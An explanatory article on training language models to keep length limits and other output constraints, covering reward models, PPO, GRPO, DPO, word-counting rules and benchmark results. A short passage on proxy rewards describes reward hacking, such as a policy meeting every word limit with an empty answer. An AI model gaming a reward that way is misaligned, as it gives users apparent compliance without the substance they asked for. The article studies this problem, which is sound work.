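# Training language models to obey length limits and other output constraints with reinforcement learning

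## Length limits, reward models and the training loop

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. People often attach conditions to their requests, such as at most 100 words, exactly three bullet points, or no commas. Reinforcement learning is one way to train a model to meet these conditions. The model writes several answers, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human judgements, from a program that checks the condition, or from a second language model acting as a judge. Most of the public evidence comes from research papers, many of them preprints, on openly available models. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

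Suppose a user types "explain photosynthesis in at most 100 words". One answer explains it well but runs to 180 words. Another is only 17 words long but doesn't explain what photosynthesis is: "Photosynthesis is a very important process that plants carry out, and life on Earth depends on it." A third covers most of the process in 30 words: "Plants use light to make sugar. Chlorophyll absorbs the light, and that energy splits water, releasing oxygen. The cell then uses the captured energy to build sugar from carbon dioxide."

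The user's instruction combines a *request*, to explain photosynthesis, with a *constraint*, the 100-word limit. A constraint is an explicit requirement on the form or content of the output, stated in addition to the request. The 180-word answer fulfils the request but breaks the constraint, while the 17-word answer meets the constraint but doesn't fulfil the request. Anyone can check the constraint by counting words, but rating the explanation takes some knowledge of biology and of what the reader wants. A *verifier* is a program, or a language model used as a judge, that decides whether a response meets a constraint. The simplest example is a program that counts words.

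### One round of training

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. In each round of training, the policy generates one or more responses, called *rollouts*, to a prompt from a dataset, and a reward function gives each rollout a score. The algorithm subtracts the expected reward for the prompt from this score to get the *advantage*. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the rollout's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The updated policy generates the rollouts in the next round.

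Lambert points out how far this is from textbook reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes many actions and each one changes its situation. Here the whole response usually counts as one action with one reward. When the 180-word answer scores badly, the update therefore lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the first hundred good words. The score doesn't show which sentences were unnecessary, so the policy has to learn that by trying many answers.

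How quickly training makes a response more likely depends on its current probability as well as its reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version of their setting, a response's logit (the score that determines its probability) grows at a rate equal to its current probability multiplied by its advantage. Responses that score below expectation generally do not become more likely. If two responses have the same positive advantage, the logit of the more likely one grows faster. So if the reward scored the empty 17-word answer and the good 30-word answer equally, a policy that already favoured the empty one would come to favour it more. Real networks are more complicated than this model, but Shang and colleagues found that insights from it carried over to experiments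 on language models.

### From human preferences to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to supply the reward. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. They then collect human preferences between pairs of responses and use them to fit a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they run the loop described above with that score as the reward.

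The second step needs a rule linking scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of one point means that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the preferences that people actually expressed come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Only differences in score matter. Nor does the formula single out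 a stated limit: if the labelers compared answers to prompts without one, the reward model has had little occasion to learn what keeping a limit is worth.

In the third step the policy does not chase the score without restraint. The standard objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

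Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this *KL penalty* keeps the policy close to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

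The objective has an exact solution on paper, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is worth feeding a word limit into this. Let the reward be 1 for an answer within 100 words and 0 for anything longer, and suppose the reference policy keeps the limit 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal policy keeps it about 65% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.2$ about 97%. Among the answers that keep the limit, though, the proportions stay exactly as they were. If the reference policy was twice as likely to give the empty answer as the good short one, so is the ideal policy. A reward for length alone can move probability from long answers to short ones, but it has no preference among the short ones.

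### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Computing that ideal policy directly is impractical because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, uses sampled responses to move the model toward that policy. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected reward, and PPO uses this estimate to compute the advantage. PPO also clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive for large changes in a single update.

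The value model is expensive. It is typically about as large as the policy, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, observes, and it must learn to predict a reward that arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, 64 of them in that paper, and each rollout's advantage is its standing within the group:

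$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The clipping stays, but the KL penalty moves from the reward to the training objective.

The table treats the three photosynthesis answers as a very small group and shows their advantages under two rewards. The first is a word counter that gives a reward of 1 for at most 100 words. The second is a reward model that we assume rates the explanation without accounting for the limit; its scores are invented for illustration.

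| Answer | Counter reward | Advantage | Reward-model score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 180 words | 0 | −1.41 | 0.9 | +0.84 |
| Empty, 17 words | 1 | +0.71 | 0.1 | −1.40 |
| Good, 30 words | 1 | +0.71 | 0.8 | +0.56 |

The counter gives the empty answer the same reward as the good short one, and the reward model gives its highest score to the answer that breaks the limit. Neither alone singles out the 30-word answer, which is why much of the work on constraints concerns how to combine a check with a measure of quality.

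GRPO works with any numerical reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) formulates it with a verifier reward of 1 or 0, the same form as a pass-or-fail word limit. With this kind of reward, a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail provides no learning signal, because every reward equals the group mean. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. To encourage exploration, it also drops the KL penalty, which is common but not universal in this literature.

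Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and without generating rollouts during training. It rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that the reward becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, and puts this into the Bradley-Terry model, where the shared term cancels:

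$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly. Strictly speaking, DPO is not reinforcement learning because it has no sampling loop, but it aims at the same objective, and researchers studying length control use it alongside PPO and GRPO.

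### Where the reward comes from

These algorithms all work regardless of where the preferences or scores come from. With human preferences, the reward reflects what labelers liked, including things nobody could write down as a rule. A program gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute, but it can check only properties that someone can code, such as a word count. Training on the output of such a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A judge model evaluates the response, often against a written list of criteria, and returns a score or a preference. It can handle a constraint like "keep the tone friendly", but it makes mistakes.

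Much of the work on length control uses RLHF's optimizers but computes the length reward by counting, without human feedback. In *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types*, Jie, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain that paying people to label whether a text meets a length requirement is expensive, while a rule does it accurately and almost instantly. They trained summarization models with PPO, and for a "less than" limit the reward was minus the number of tokens over it. Their reward function received only a standardized version of the length instruction and the generated text, so an equally long summary of a different article would have scored just as well. They therefore added a separate imitation term to the training loss to protect the quality of the summaries. The rules generally did better than the learned reward models they also tried for length.

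*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent preprint with the same division of labour, used GRPO to shorten the output of two small reasoning models. The reward is a task score minus a multiple of the fraction by which the response exceeds a token budget. The training data were mathematics problems with known answers, so neither part of the reward is based on preferences between responses.

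A counter can check a length limit exactly, but the user wanted a good explanation within the limit, and the count is only a partial sign of that. A *proxy reward* is a measurable score that stands in for what is wanted. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not help the intended goal, or that harm it. For example, a policy might learn to meet every word limit with something like the 17-word answer. Reward models are proxies for human preferences, and Shang and colleagues stress that so-called verifiable rewards are often imperfect proxies too. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, for instance, usually does not check the steps.

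### Length in early RLHF for summarization

Answer length was already a complication in one of the first large applications of RLHF to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the summarization model against it. Labelers preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation.

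The researchers tried to keep length from affecting the results by using only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. But labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI's account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the models converged to the longest length allowed. It was therefore unclear how much of the measured improvement came from better summarizing and how much came from longer summaries.

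To separate the effect of length from that of quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted which of two summaries labelers would prefer. Its inputs included the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths, and setting this to zero gives the predicted preference between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the human-written summaries fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length also explained roughly a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

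Most of the improvement survived, but losing a third of it to length is a lot when the human-written summaries varied by only 24 tokens. The correction is also rougher than it looks from the figures. It assumes that length affects preferences in a regular way, and a longer summary can cover more of the post, so some of what the regression removes may be real quality. OpenAI noted that people weigh brevity against coverage differently depending on what a summary is for. The adjustment applied only to the comparison after training. The reward contained no term for length, so the models still wrote summaries as long as the cap allowed.

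## Stating a length limit and measuring whether it is kept

Designers must define a length limit precisely before they can include it in a reward. To enforce "at most 100 words", a program needs rules for what counts as a word, which parts of the output to count and how to treat an answer of 101 words. Benchmarks use different rules, so the same model can appear to follow length limits well on one and poorly on another.

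### Units and counters

Tokens are the natural unit for whoever pays for the computing, since a model does one step of work per token. But users rarely know what a token is, and different models divide text differently, so a paragraph's token count depends on the model. Words and sentences mean more to readers. Characters suit fixed-size form fields and languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words.

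Models follow length limits more or less closely depending on whether the limit is in words or tokens, and the better unit varies by model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked small open models to summarize US government reports at lengths between 100 and 400 tokens or words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed the target by an average of 109 tokens when the limit was in tokens, but by only 33 words when it was in words. Qwen3-8B missed by 52 tokens and 61 words. The researchers also asked each model to estimate the length of its own summaries, and the estimates were worse for longer summaries. Llama estimated words better than tokens, which is consistent with its better control of words.

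Even when everyone agrees on words, two sensible programs can disagree. Take this answer to a request for at most 20 words:

> Plants don't eat soil. They're solar-powered: chlorophyll captures light, and the plant's cells turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts words by splitting the text at spaces and line breaks. That gives 20 words, so the answer passes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, uses the word splitter in NLTK, a common Python toolkit for language processing, and ignores punctuation. NLTK separates contractions and possessives, so "don't" becomes "do" and "n't". This gives 23 words, so the answer fails. Splitting at spaces and hyphens would give 21.

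Splitting at spaces can also give a higher count than the NLTK rule. It counts the hyphen that opens a bulleted line as a word, whereas the NLTK rule drops it. But a full web address is one word when split at spaces and at least two by the NLTK rule, which breaks it at the colon. A Chinese paragraph without spaces counts as one word when split at spaces, so it meets a 100-word maximum however long it is.

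The counting method matters when the limit is as short as 20 words or the target is exact, because a model trained against one counter may lose points under another. It makes little difference for a 300-word essay with a generous limit.

### The type of limit and the text it covers

A limit can set a maximum, a minimum, an exact length or a range. Exact lengths are much harder to meet than ranges. Zhan and colleagues gave models 100 short factual or explanatory requests and asked for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, or for anything from 8 to 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit the exact count in 56% of its answers and stayed within the range in all of them. The six models with usable results on both tasks averaged 47% for exact counts and 89% for the range.

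A tolerance turns an exact target into a narrow range. Xiao and colleagues accept an error of 10 words or tokens but no error in the number of sentences. A 10-word allowance is strict for a 400-word summary but would be very lenient for a 20-word caption, so a percentage tolerance makes more sense when targets vary widely.

Measuring length also requires deciding which text to count. Zhan and colleagues count all visible text, including headings, formatting marks, and sentences such as "Here is your answer". They applied the same rule when they asked for JSON, a structured data format, with nothing around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0%. Across the six models in that test, nearly all failures were outputs that a program couldn't parse, and almost none were due to wrong field names. Correct JSON inside a code block or below an introductory sentence would fail in this way.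 A developer who wants to allow such wrapping needs a checker that removes it before parsing.

Reasoning models raise a further problem because the user may never read the text they write before the answer. A limit meant to control computing costs should include that text, but a user who asks for 100 words presumably means the answer. Leaving the reasoning out of the count also gives the model room to plan. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *LIFEBench* that reasoning models calibrated their output length to some extent during the intermediate steps.

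The developer also has to decide whether every response must fit the limit or only the average. An average is enough for a computing budget, where a short answer makes up for a long one, but it doesn't help someone filling in a form that accepts at most 100 words. Average length is also a poor guide to compliance. When the Meta and New York University researchers tested models on prompts with word limits, Mistral Large and Llama-2-70B-Chat averaged 158 and 162 words, but Mistral Large broke the limit in 17.6% of its answers and Llama in 28.2%.

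### Measures of compliance

Suppose a model gives $N$ responses with lengths $L_i$ under limits $m_i$. Three simple measures are the violation rate $V$ (written here for a maximum), the mean absolute deviation $A$, and the relative deviation $D_i$ of a single response:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[L_i > m_i], \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |L_i - m_i|, \qquad D_i = \frac{L_i - m_i}{m_i}.$$

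The violation rate measures how often a model misses the target length, and the mean absolute deviation measures how far off it is on average. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose every request asks for exactly 100 words. A model that always writes 101 has a violation rate of 100% but a mean deviation of one word. A model that writes exactly 100 words nine times out of ten and 300 the tenth time has a violation rate of only 10%, but its mean deviation is 20 words. Real models can resemble the first one on short targets. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, eleven models missed the exact count in about half of their answers, yet the average error was only 0.71 words.

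Relative deviation takes account of scale, since 20 extra words are a serious breach of a 40-word limit and a trivial one at 4,000. It has a sign, so an answer 50% too long cancels one 50% too short if someone averages them carelessly. Zhang and colleagues get around this by converting each deviation into a length score between 0 and 100. For exact targets the score is

$$S = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5D} & \text{if } D < 0,\\ 100\,e^{-2D} & \text{if } D \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

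With a 100-word target, an answer of 110 words scores 82 and one of 90 words scores 61. Zhang and colleagues justify the heavier penalty for short answers by reasoning that a reader can delete surplus text. That is fair for a draft article, but a form field needs the opposite weighting, because ten extra words may make the answer unusable.

None of these measures accounts for the quality of the answer. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* therefore adds a win rate against baseline answers that keep the limit. A response that is too long loses automatically; if it fits, a judge model picks the better of the two answers. A model can score well only by keeping the limit and answering well, but a low score doesn't show whether length or quality was the problem.

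### Four benchmarks

The same paper introduced AlpacaEval-LI, where LI stands for "length-instructed". It builds on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general requests that range from brainstorming to mathematics. The researchers dropped the three that already stated a length, which left 802. For each remaining request, they collected answers written without a length limit from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, three strong models of the time. The shortest answer became the baseline, and its word count became the limit. This ensures that a capable model can write a reasonable answer within the limit. The judge, GPT-4, receives the request without the limit.

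Several of the best-known models of 2024 often exceeded the limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so in 49.3% of its answers, GPT-4o in 39.0% and Claude 3 Opus in 37.0%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a far smaller model, exceeded it in only 7.0%, but its win rate was 22.5% against 29.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. These win rates understate the difference in quality because GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit so often. When it kept the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% of its comparisons, against about 24% for Llama, though this comparison is rough because the two models didn't keep the limit on the same requests. The proposed remedy, length-instruction fine-tuning, adds limits to existing preference data.

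IFEval and IFBench cover many kinds of constraint, including length. IFEval, from 2023, has 25 constraint templates, such as a maximum number of sentences, and checks each with a short Python function. By 2025 it no longer separated strong models well. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many leading models scored above 80%, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, and argued that developers had overfitted to those 25 templates.

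The IFBench benchmark attaches 58 new constraints to 300 prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt. One constraint sets a range of words, another requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. Python functions check the outputs. Strict accuracy uses the output as written, while loose accuracy also accepts an output that passes once its first or last line or some formatting is removed, so that an introductory sentence need not cause a failure. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models in early 2025, scored below 50%. The release also included 29 separate constraints for training.

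An overall score on either benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model obeys word limits. Pyatkin and colleagues started some of their training from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It passed 94% of IFEval's format checks but only 69% of its length checks.

LIFEBench tests only whether models follow length instructions. Zhang and colleagues made 10,800 prompts by combining each of 360 tasks in English and Chinese (questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing) with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 and three types of limit: exactly, at most and at least. A program counts words in English and characters in Chinese. Of the 26 models they tested in 2025, 23 had an average length score below 60 for exact targets. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4. Scores were reasonable for short targets and fell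 sharply for long ones.

For maximums, 19 models scored above 90, but a model can score well without adjusting its length to the limit. A 300-word answer, for example, satisfies the five maximums from 512 words upward. *Length Value Model* (2026) keeps the tasks, lengths and scoring but counts tokens instead of words, so its scores are not comparable with the originals.

All four benchmarks check length by counting, so only the win rate in AlpacaEval-LI would penalize an empty answer that fits the limit.

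### Results from 2026

The models that Zhan and colleagues tested in June 2026 still had difficulty producing exact word counts, at least with short targets and, for GPT-5.5, without reasoning. The more surprising finding concerns wording. They phrased the same requests, with the same targets of 5 to 12 words, in several ways, ran each version three times, and counted the words the same way throughout. The table shows the percentage of answers with exactly the right number of words.

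| Model | "Answer using exactly N words" | "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | "Use no word count except N" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.7 | 42.7 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.7 | 39.0 | 31.7 |

Some of these phrasings are clumsy, but clumsiness doesn't fully explain the lower compliance. Five people all understood "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words, yet compliance was 12 points lower than with the plain instruction. The number's position also mattered in ordinary sentences. In a test of nine models, compliance was 54.9% for "Answer using exactly N words" and 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N".

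A benchmark that states the limit in one fixed template, as AlpacaEval-LI does, partly measures how well a model handles that template. Similarly, a model trained on limits phrased in only one way may not obey them when they are phrased differently.

These tests cover only very short answers in English. Zhan and colleagues also excluded two Gemini models from the main comparisons because the models' saved outputs averaged only about three words whatever the target. The researchers could not rule out that their own software had extracted the text incorrectly.

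### Keeping a limit without training

The simplest method is to state the limit in the prompt. For some models, this prevents most violations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded the AlpacaEval-LI limits in 88.6% of its answers without a length instruction, and the instruction reduced this to the 7.0% reported above. For the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the rate fell only from 77.1% to 49.3%.

Truncating the answer at the limit guarantees compliance with any maximum, but it can't enforce a minimum. It may also cut a sentence in half, and it removes whatever the model left for the end. Even a generous limit can remove content. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write planning briefs, sets a limit of 3,000 words and truncates the output. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.485 under this limit and 0.562 without it, when its output was three times as long. The uncapped prompt also omitted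 the length instruction, so the difference can't be attributed to truncation alone, but it shows that a fair comparison of quality requires the same limit.

Xiao and colleagues paused generation at the end of each sentence to insert a count of the output's length so far. With word targets, the share of Qwen3-8B's government-report summaries within 10 words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, while a judge model's quality rating barely changed, from 4.95 to 4.93. The method worked less well on open-ended questions because models sometimes reached the target by giving a worse answer.

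Another option is to sample several answers and keep one that fits. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the average number of tries until the first success is $1/p$, and the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that complies 30% of the time needs about 3.3 tries on average to succeed, and nine tries give a 96% chance of at least one success. That may be acceptable for a short answer. At a compliance rate of 7.7%, the average rises to 13 tries, and reaching a 96% chance takes about 40.

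In *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1 started from that rate, writing news summaries of exactly the requested length 7.7% of the time. Plain resampling, with up to five further tries, raised this to 38.8%, close to the 38% that the formula gives for six tries. With up to 100 further tries, the formula predicts almost certain success, but the measured rate was 95.3%. This is probably because $p$ differs between prompts, and a few prompts, hidden by the average rate, are so hard for the model that extra tries hardly help.

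Their own method revises an answer instead of starting again. A program counts the words, and the next prompt asks the model to add or delete the difference. The method then accepts the revision $y'$ in place of the current answer $y$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{f(y')\,s(y')}{f(y)\,s(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is 1 divided by the distance from the target length and $s$ is the model's own rating of the answer's quality. (The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly.) With up to five rounds and one candidate at a time, 93.3% of the summaries had exactly the right length. With 16 candidates in parallel, the figure was 100%, and the summaries overlapped with human-written ones as much as before.

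On AlpacaEval-LI, the method raised Llama 3.1's compliance from 91.6% to 99.8% and its win rate from 71.6% to 76.7%. If the repaired answers had won as often as the others, the win rate would have reached about 78%, so the repairs seem to have lowered quality only slightly. Gu and colleagues did not compare their method with training, and they acknowledge that it needs extra computation for each answer.

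So a user who needs only a few answers of the right length, and can wait for them, does not need to train the model. The main reason to train is to save computation. Resampling at a 30% success rate more than triples the computation for every answer for as long as the model is in use, whereas most of the computation for training is done once. Resampling also prevents an application from showing text as the model writes it, because the program must check the complete answer before accepting it.

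Training with a reward that checks only length does not produce better answers than resampling. Resampling until an answer fits the limit draws from the model's original distribution, restricted to answers that comply. The optimal policy for a pass-or-fail length reward approaches the same distribution as the KL penalty shrinks.

The two approaches also do poorly on the same prompts. GRPO learns from differences within a group of rollouts, and Pyatkin and colleagues, who used it to train on constraints, sampled 16 rollouts per prompt. When 30% of rollouts comply, a group of 16 almost always contains at least one success. When only 7.7% comply, about 28% of groups contain none, and in those groups a pass/fail reward scores an answer one word over the limit the same as an answer 80 words over.

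## Turning a length limit into a reward

A pass/fail reward ignores how far an answer misses its limit. Jie, Meng and colleagues based the reward on the size of the miss in *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and kept the same formulas in their 2024 paper on several types of limit.

The table shows the reward for each type, where $L$ is the output length in tokens. The last two columns give the rewards for outputs of 90 and 130 tokens.

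| Instruction | Reward | 90 tokens | 130 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | $-\max(0,\,100-L)$ | −10 | 0 |
| Less than 100 | $-\max(0,\,L-100)$ | 0 | −30 |
| Equal to 100 | $-\lvert L-100\rvert$ | −10 | −30 |
| Between 80 and 120 | $-(\max(0,\,80-L)+\max(0,\,L-120))$ | 0 | −10 |

The reward is zero, the maximum, for any length inside the limit and falls by one point for each token outside it. The formulas count the limit itself as allowed, so an output of exactly 100 tokens gets the maximum reward for both "less than 100" and "more than 100". Jie and colleagues also measure error in tests as the number of tokens outside the limit, so a mean error of 14 tokens is an average reward of −14.

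### From the user's wording to a target

The formulas need a type of limit and a number, but users phrase their limits in many ways. Jie and colleagues trained a separate small model to extract the limit from the message. Their best version used BERT, an older language model suited to classifying text, to predict a minimum and a maximum length. For example, "less than 100" becomes a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

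They wrote about 20 phrasings for each type and held back 30% of them for testing. The extractor got 99.9% of the held-back cases right. A small GPT-2 model that wrote out a standardized instruction instead of predicting numbers got 97.5%. Real messages are probably harder to read, because the same team wrote both the training and the test phrasings. Mistakes matter more in training than in a test, since a misread limit rewards the policy for a length nobody requested. Researchers who insert the limits into the prompts already know the numbers and don't need an extractor.

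The policies were GPT-2 models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. Jie and colleagues first fine-tuned them on human-written news summaries, choosing limits that each summary already met. For reinforcement learning, they drew target lengths at random from 50 to 150 tokens, so the policy also had to write summaries at lengths it had no examples of.

The program scored each finished summary once. PPO's value model normally makes its estimate before the policy writes, but here its input was the limit and the finished summary, without the article. If it had learned to count perfectly, it would have predicted every reward exactly and reduced every advantage to zero, so the method depended on imperfect estimates. The KL penalty was also unusual because it compared the policy with its own previous version, which restrained each step. Only the imitation term in the loss kept the policy close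 to the model from before reinforcement learning.

The same score is useful after training. Jie and colleagues use it in a method they call sample filtering, in which the model generates eight summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. This resembles the resampling described earlier, except that when none of the eight fits, the program returns the one that comes closest.

### Results on news summaries

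Jie and colleagues tested the models on articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and the New York Times (NYT). The table gives the mean error in tokens on an equal mix of the four types of limit.

| Dataset | Parameters | Fine-tuning only | With RL | With filtering | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 124M | 18.2 | 14.3 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 355M | 21.3 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
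| CNN/DailyMail | 774M | 6.9 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| NYT | 124M | 17.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| NYT | 355M | 13.2 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| NYT | 774M | 10.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the error in every row, but by widely varying amounts. It cut the middle model's error by more than two thirds on CNN/DailyMail and by only 4% on NYT. Filtering alone gave a lower error than reinforcement learning alone in five of the six rows, but it requires generating eight summaries for each one returned. For the largest model, adding reinforcement learning to filtering made little difference.

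For the smallest model on NYT, the 2023 preprint gives an error of 31.2 tokens before reinforcement learning, while the 2024 paper gives 17.6, with the other figures in the row unchanged. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the error by either 66% or 40%, depending on which baseline is correct.

The gains from reinforcement learning varied by type of limit. Human-written summaries in CNN/DailyMail average 71 tokens, while the random targets average 100, so the smallest model's mean error on "less than" limits was only 0.5 tokens before reinforcement learning and 0.4 after it. For "more than" limits, the error fell from 39.9 to 13.8, and for exact lengths from 26.1 to 13.6. On NYT, where the human-written summaries average 104 tokens, the "less than" error started higher and fell from 10.3 to 1.0. Results for "less than" limits therefore depend heavily on how long the model's answers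 are by default. These errors are averages, so they don't show how many summaries met their limits.

Quality seemed to hold up, though the measures were crude. Jie and colleagues compared the output with human-written summaries, using ROUGE for shared words and BERTScore for similar meaning. They chose the training checkpoint with the lowest length error among those where BERTScore had fallen by less than one point, so the selection ruled out a larger BERTScore loss on the validation data. On CNN/DailyMail, the smallest model's ROUGE-1 score for exact lengths fell from 38.1 to 35.7 with reinforcement learning. Some of that drop is expected, because a summary written to a 140-token target can't closely match a 71-token reference.

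The trained models also handled phrasings of the limit that were absent from training. The smallest model's error with both methods rose only from 3.9 to 4.1 tokens on NYT and from 7.6 to 8.1 on CNN/DailyMail. However, the input always included the standardized instruction before the user's phrasing, so the model never had to infer the limit from an unfamiliar phrasing alone.

The preprint also compares the formula with two learned reward models, which Jie and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples scored by the formula. With exact target lengths on CNN/DailyMail, the formula reduced the smallest model's error from 11.9 to 7.4 tokens, while the learned models reduced it to 9.1 and 9.3. A learned reward model has little to offer when a program can count the length directly.

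### Four rollouts under three rewards

Suppose the user asks for exactly 100 words and GRPO samples four rollouts, with 100, 90, 130 and 200 words. If the reward is minus the absolute difference between the actual and requested word counts, the rollouts get 0, −10, −30 and −100. These rewards have a mean of −35 and a standard deviation of about 39, so the 130-word answer has an advantage of $(-30+35)/39 \approx 0.13$. The table compares this reward with two pass/fail checks.

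| Reward | 100 words | 90 words | 130 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the absolute difference | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.13 | −1.66 |
| Pass only at exactly 100 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Pass within 10% of 100 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The graded reward ranks the answers correctly, but it also reinforces the 130-word answer, which is 30% too long, because the 200-word answer pulls the mean reward below that of the 130-word one. This corrects itself as the policy improves. If the fourth rollout had 105 words instead of 200, the 130-word answer would get an advantage of −1.65.

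The exact check never reinforces a wrong length, but it penalizes the 90-word answer, which most people would accept, as heavily as the 200-word one. With the tolerance, the 90-word answer counts as a success, but answers of 130 and 200 words still get the same reward.

The two rewards differ most when no rollout passes. If the first answer had 98 words instead of 100, the exact check would give every rollout zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The graded advantages would hardly change, at 0.87, 0.66, 0.14 and −1.67. A policy that rarely hits the target can therefore start improving under a graded reward long before it produces a success that a pass/fail reward could reinforce.

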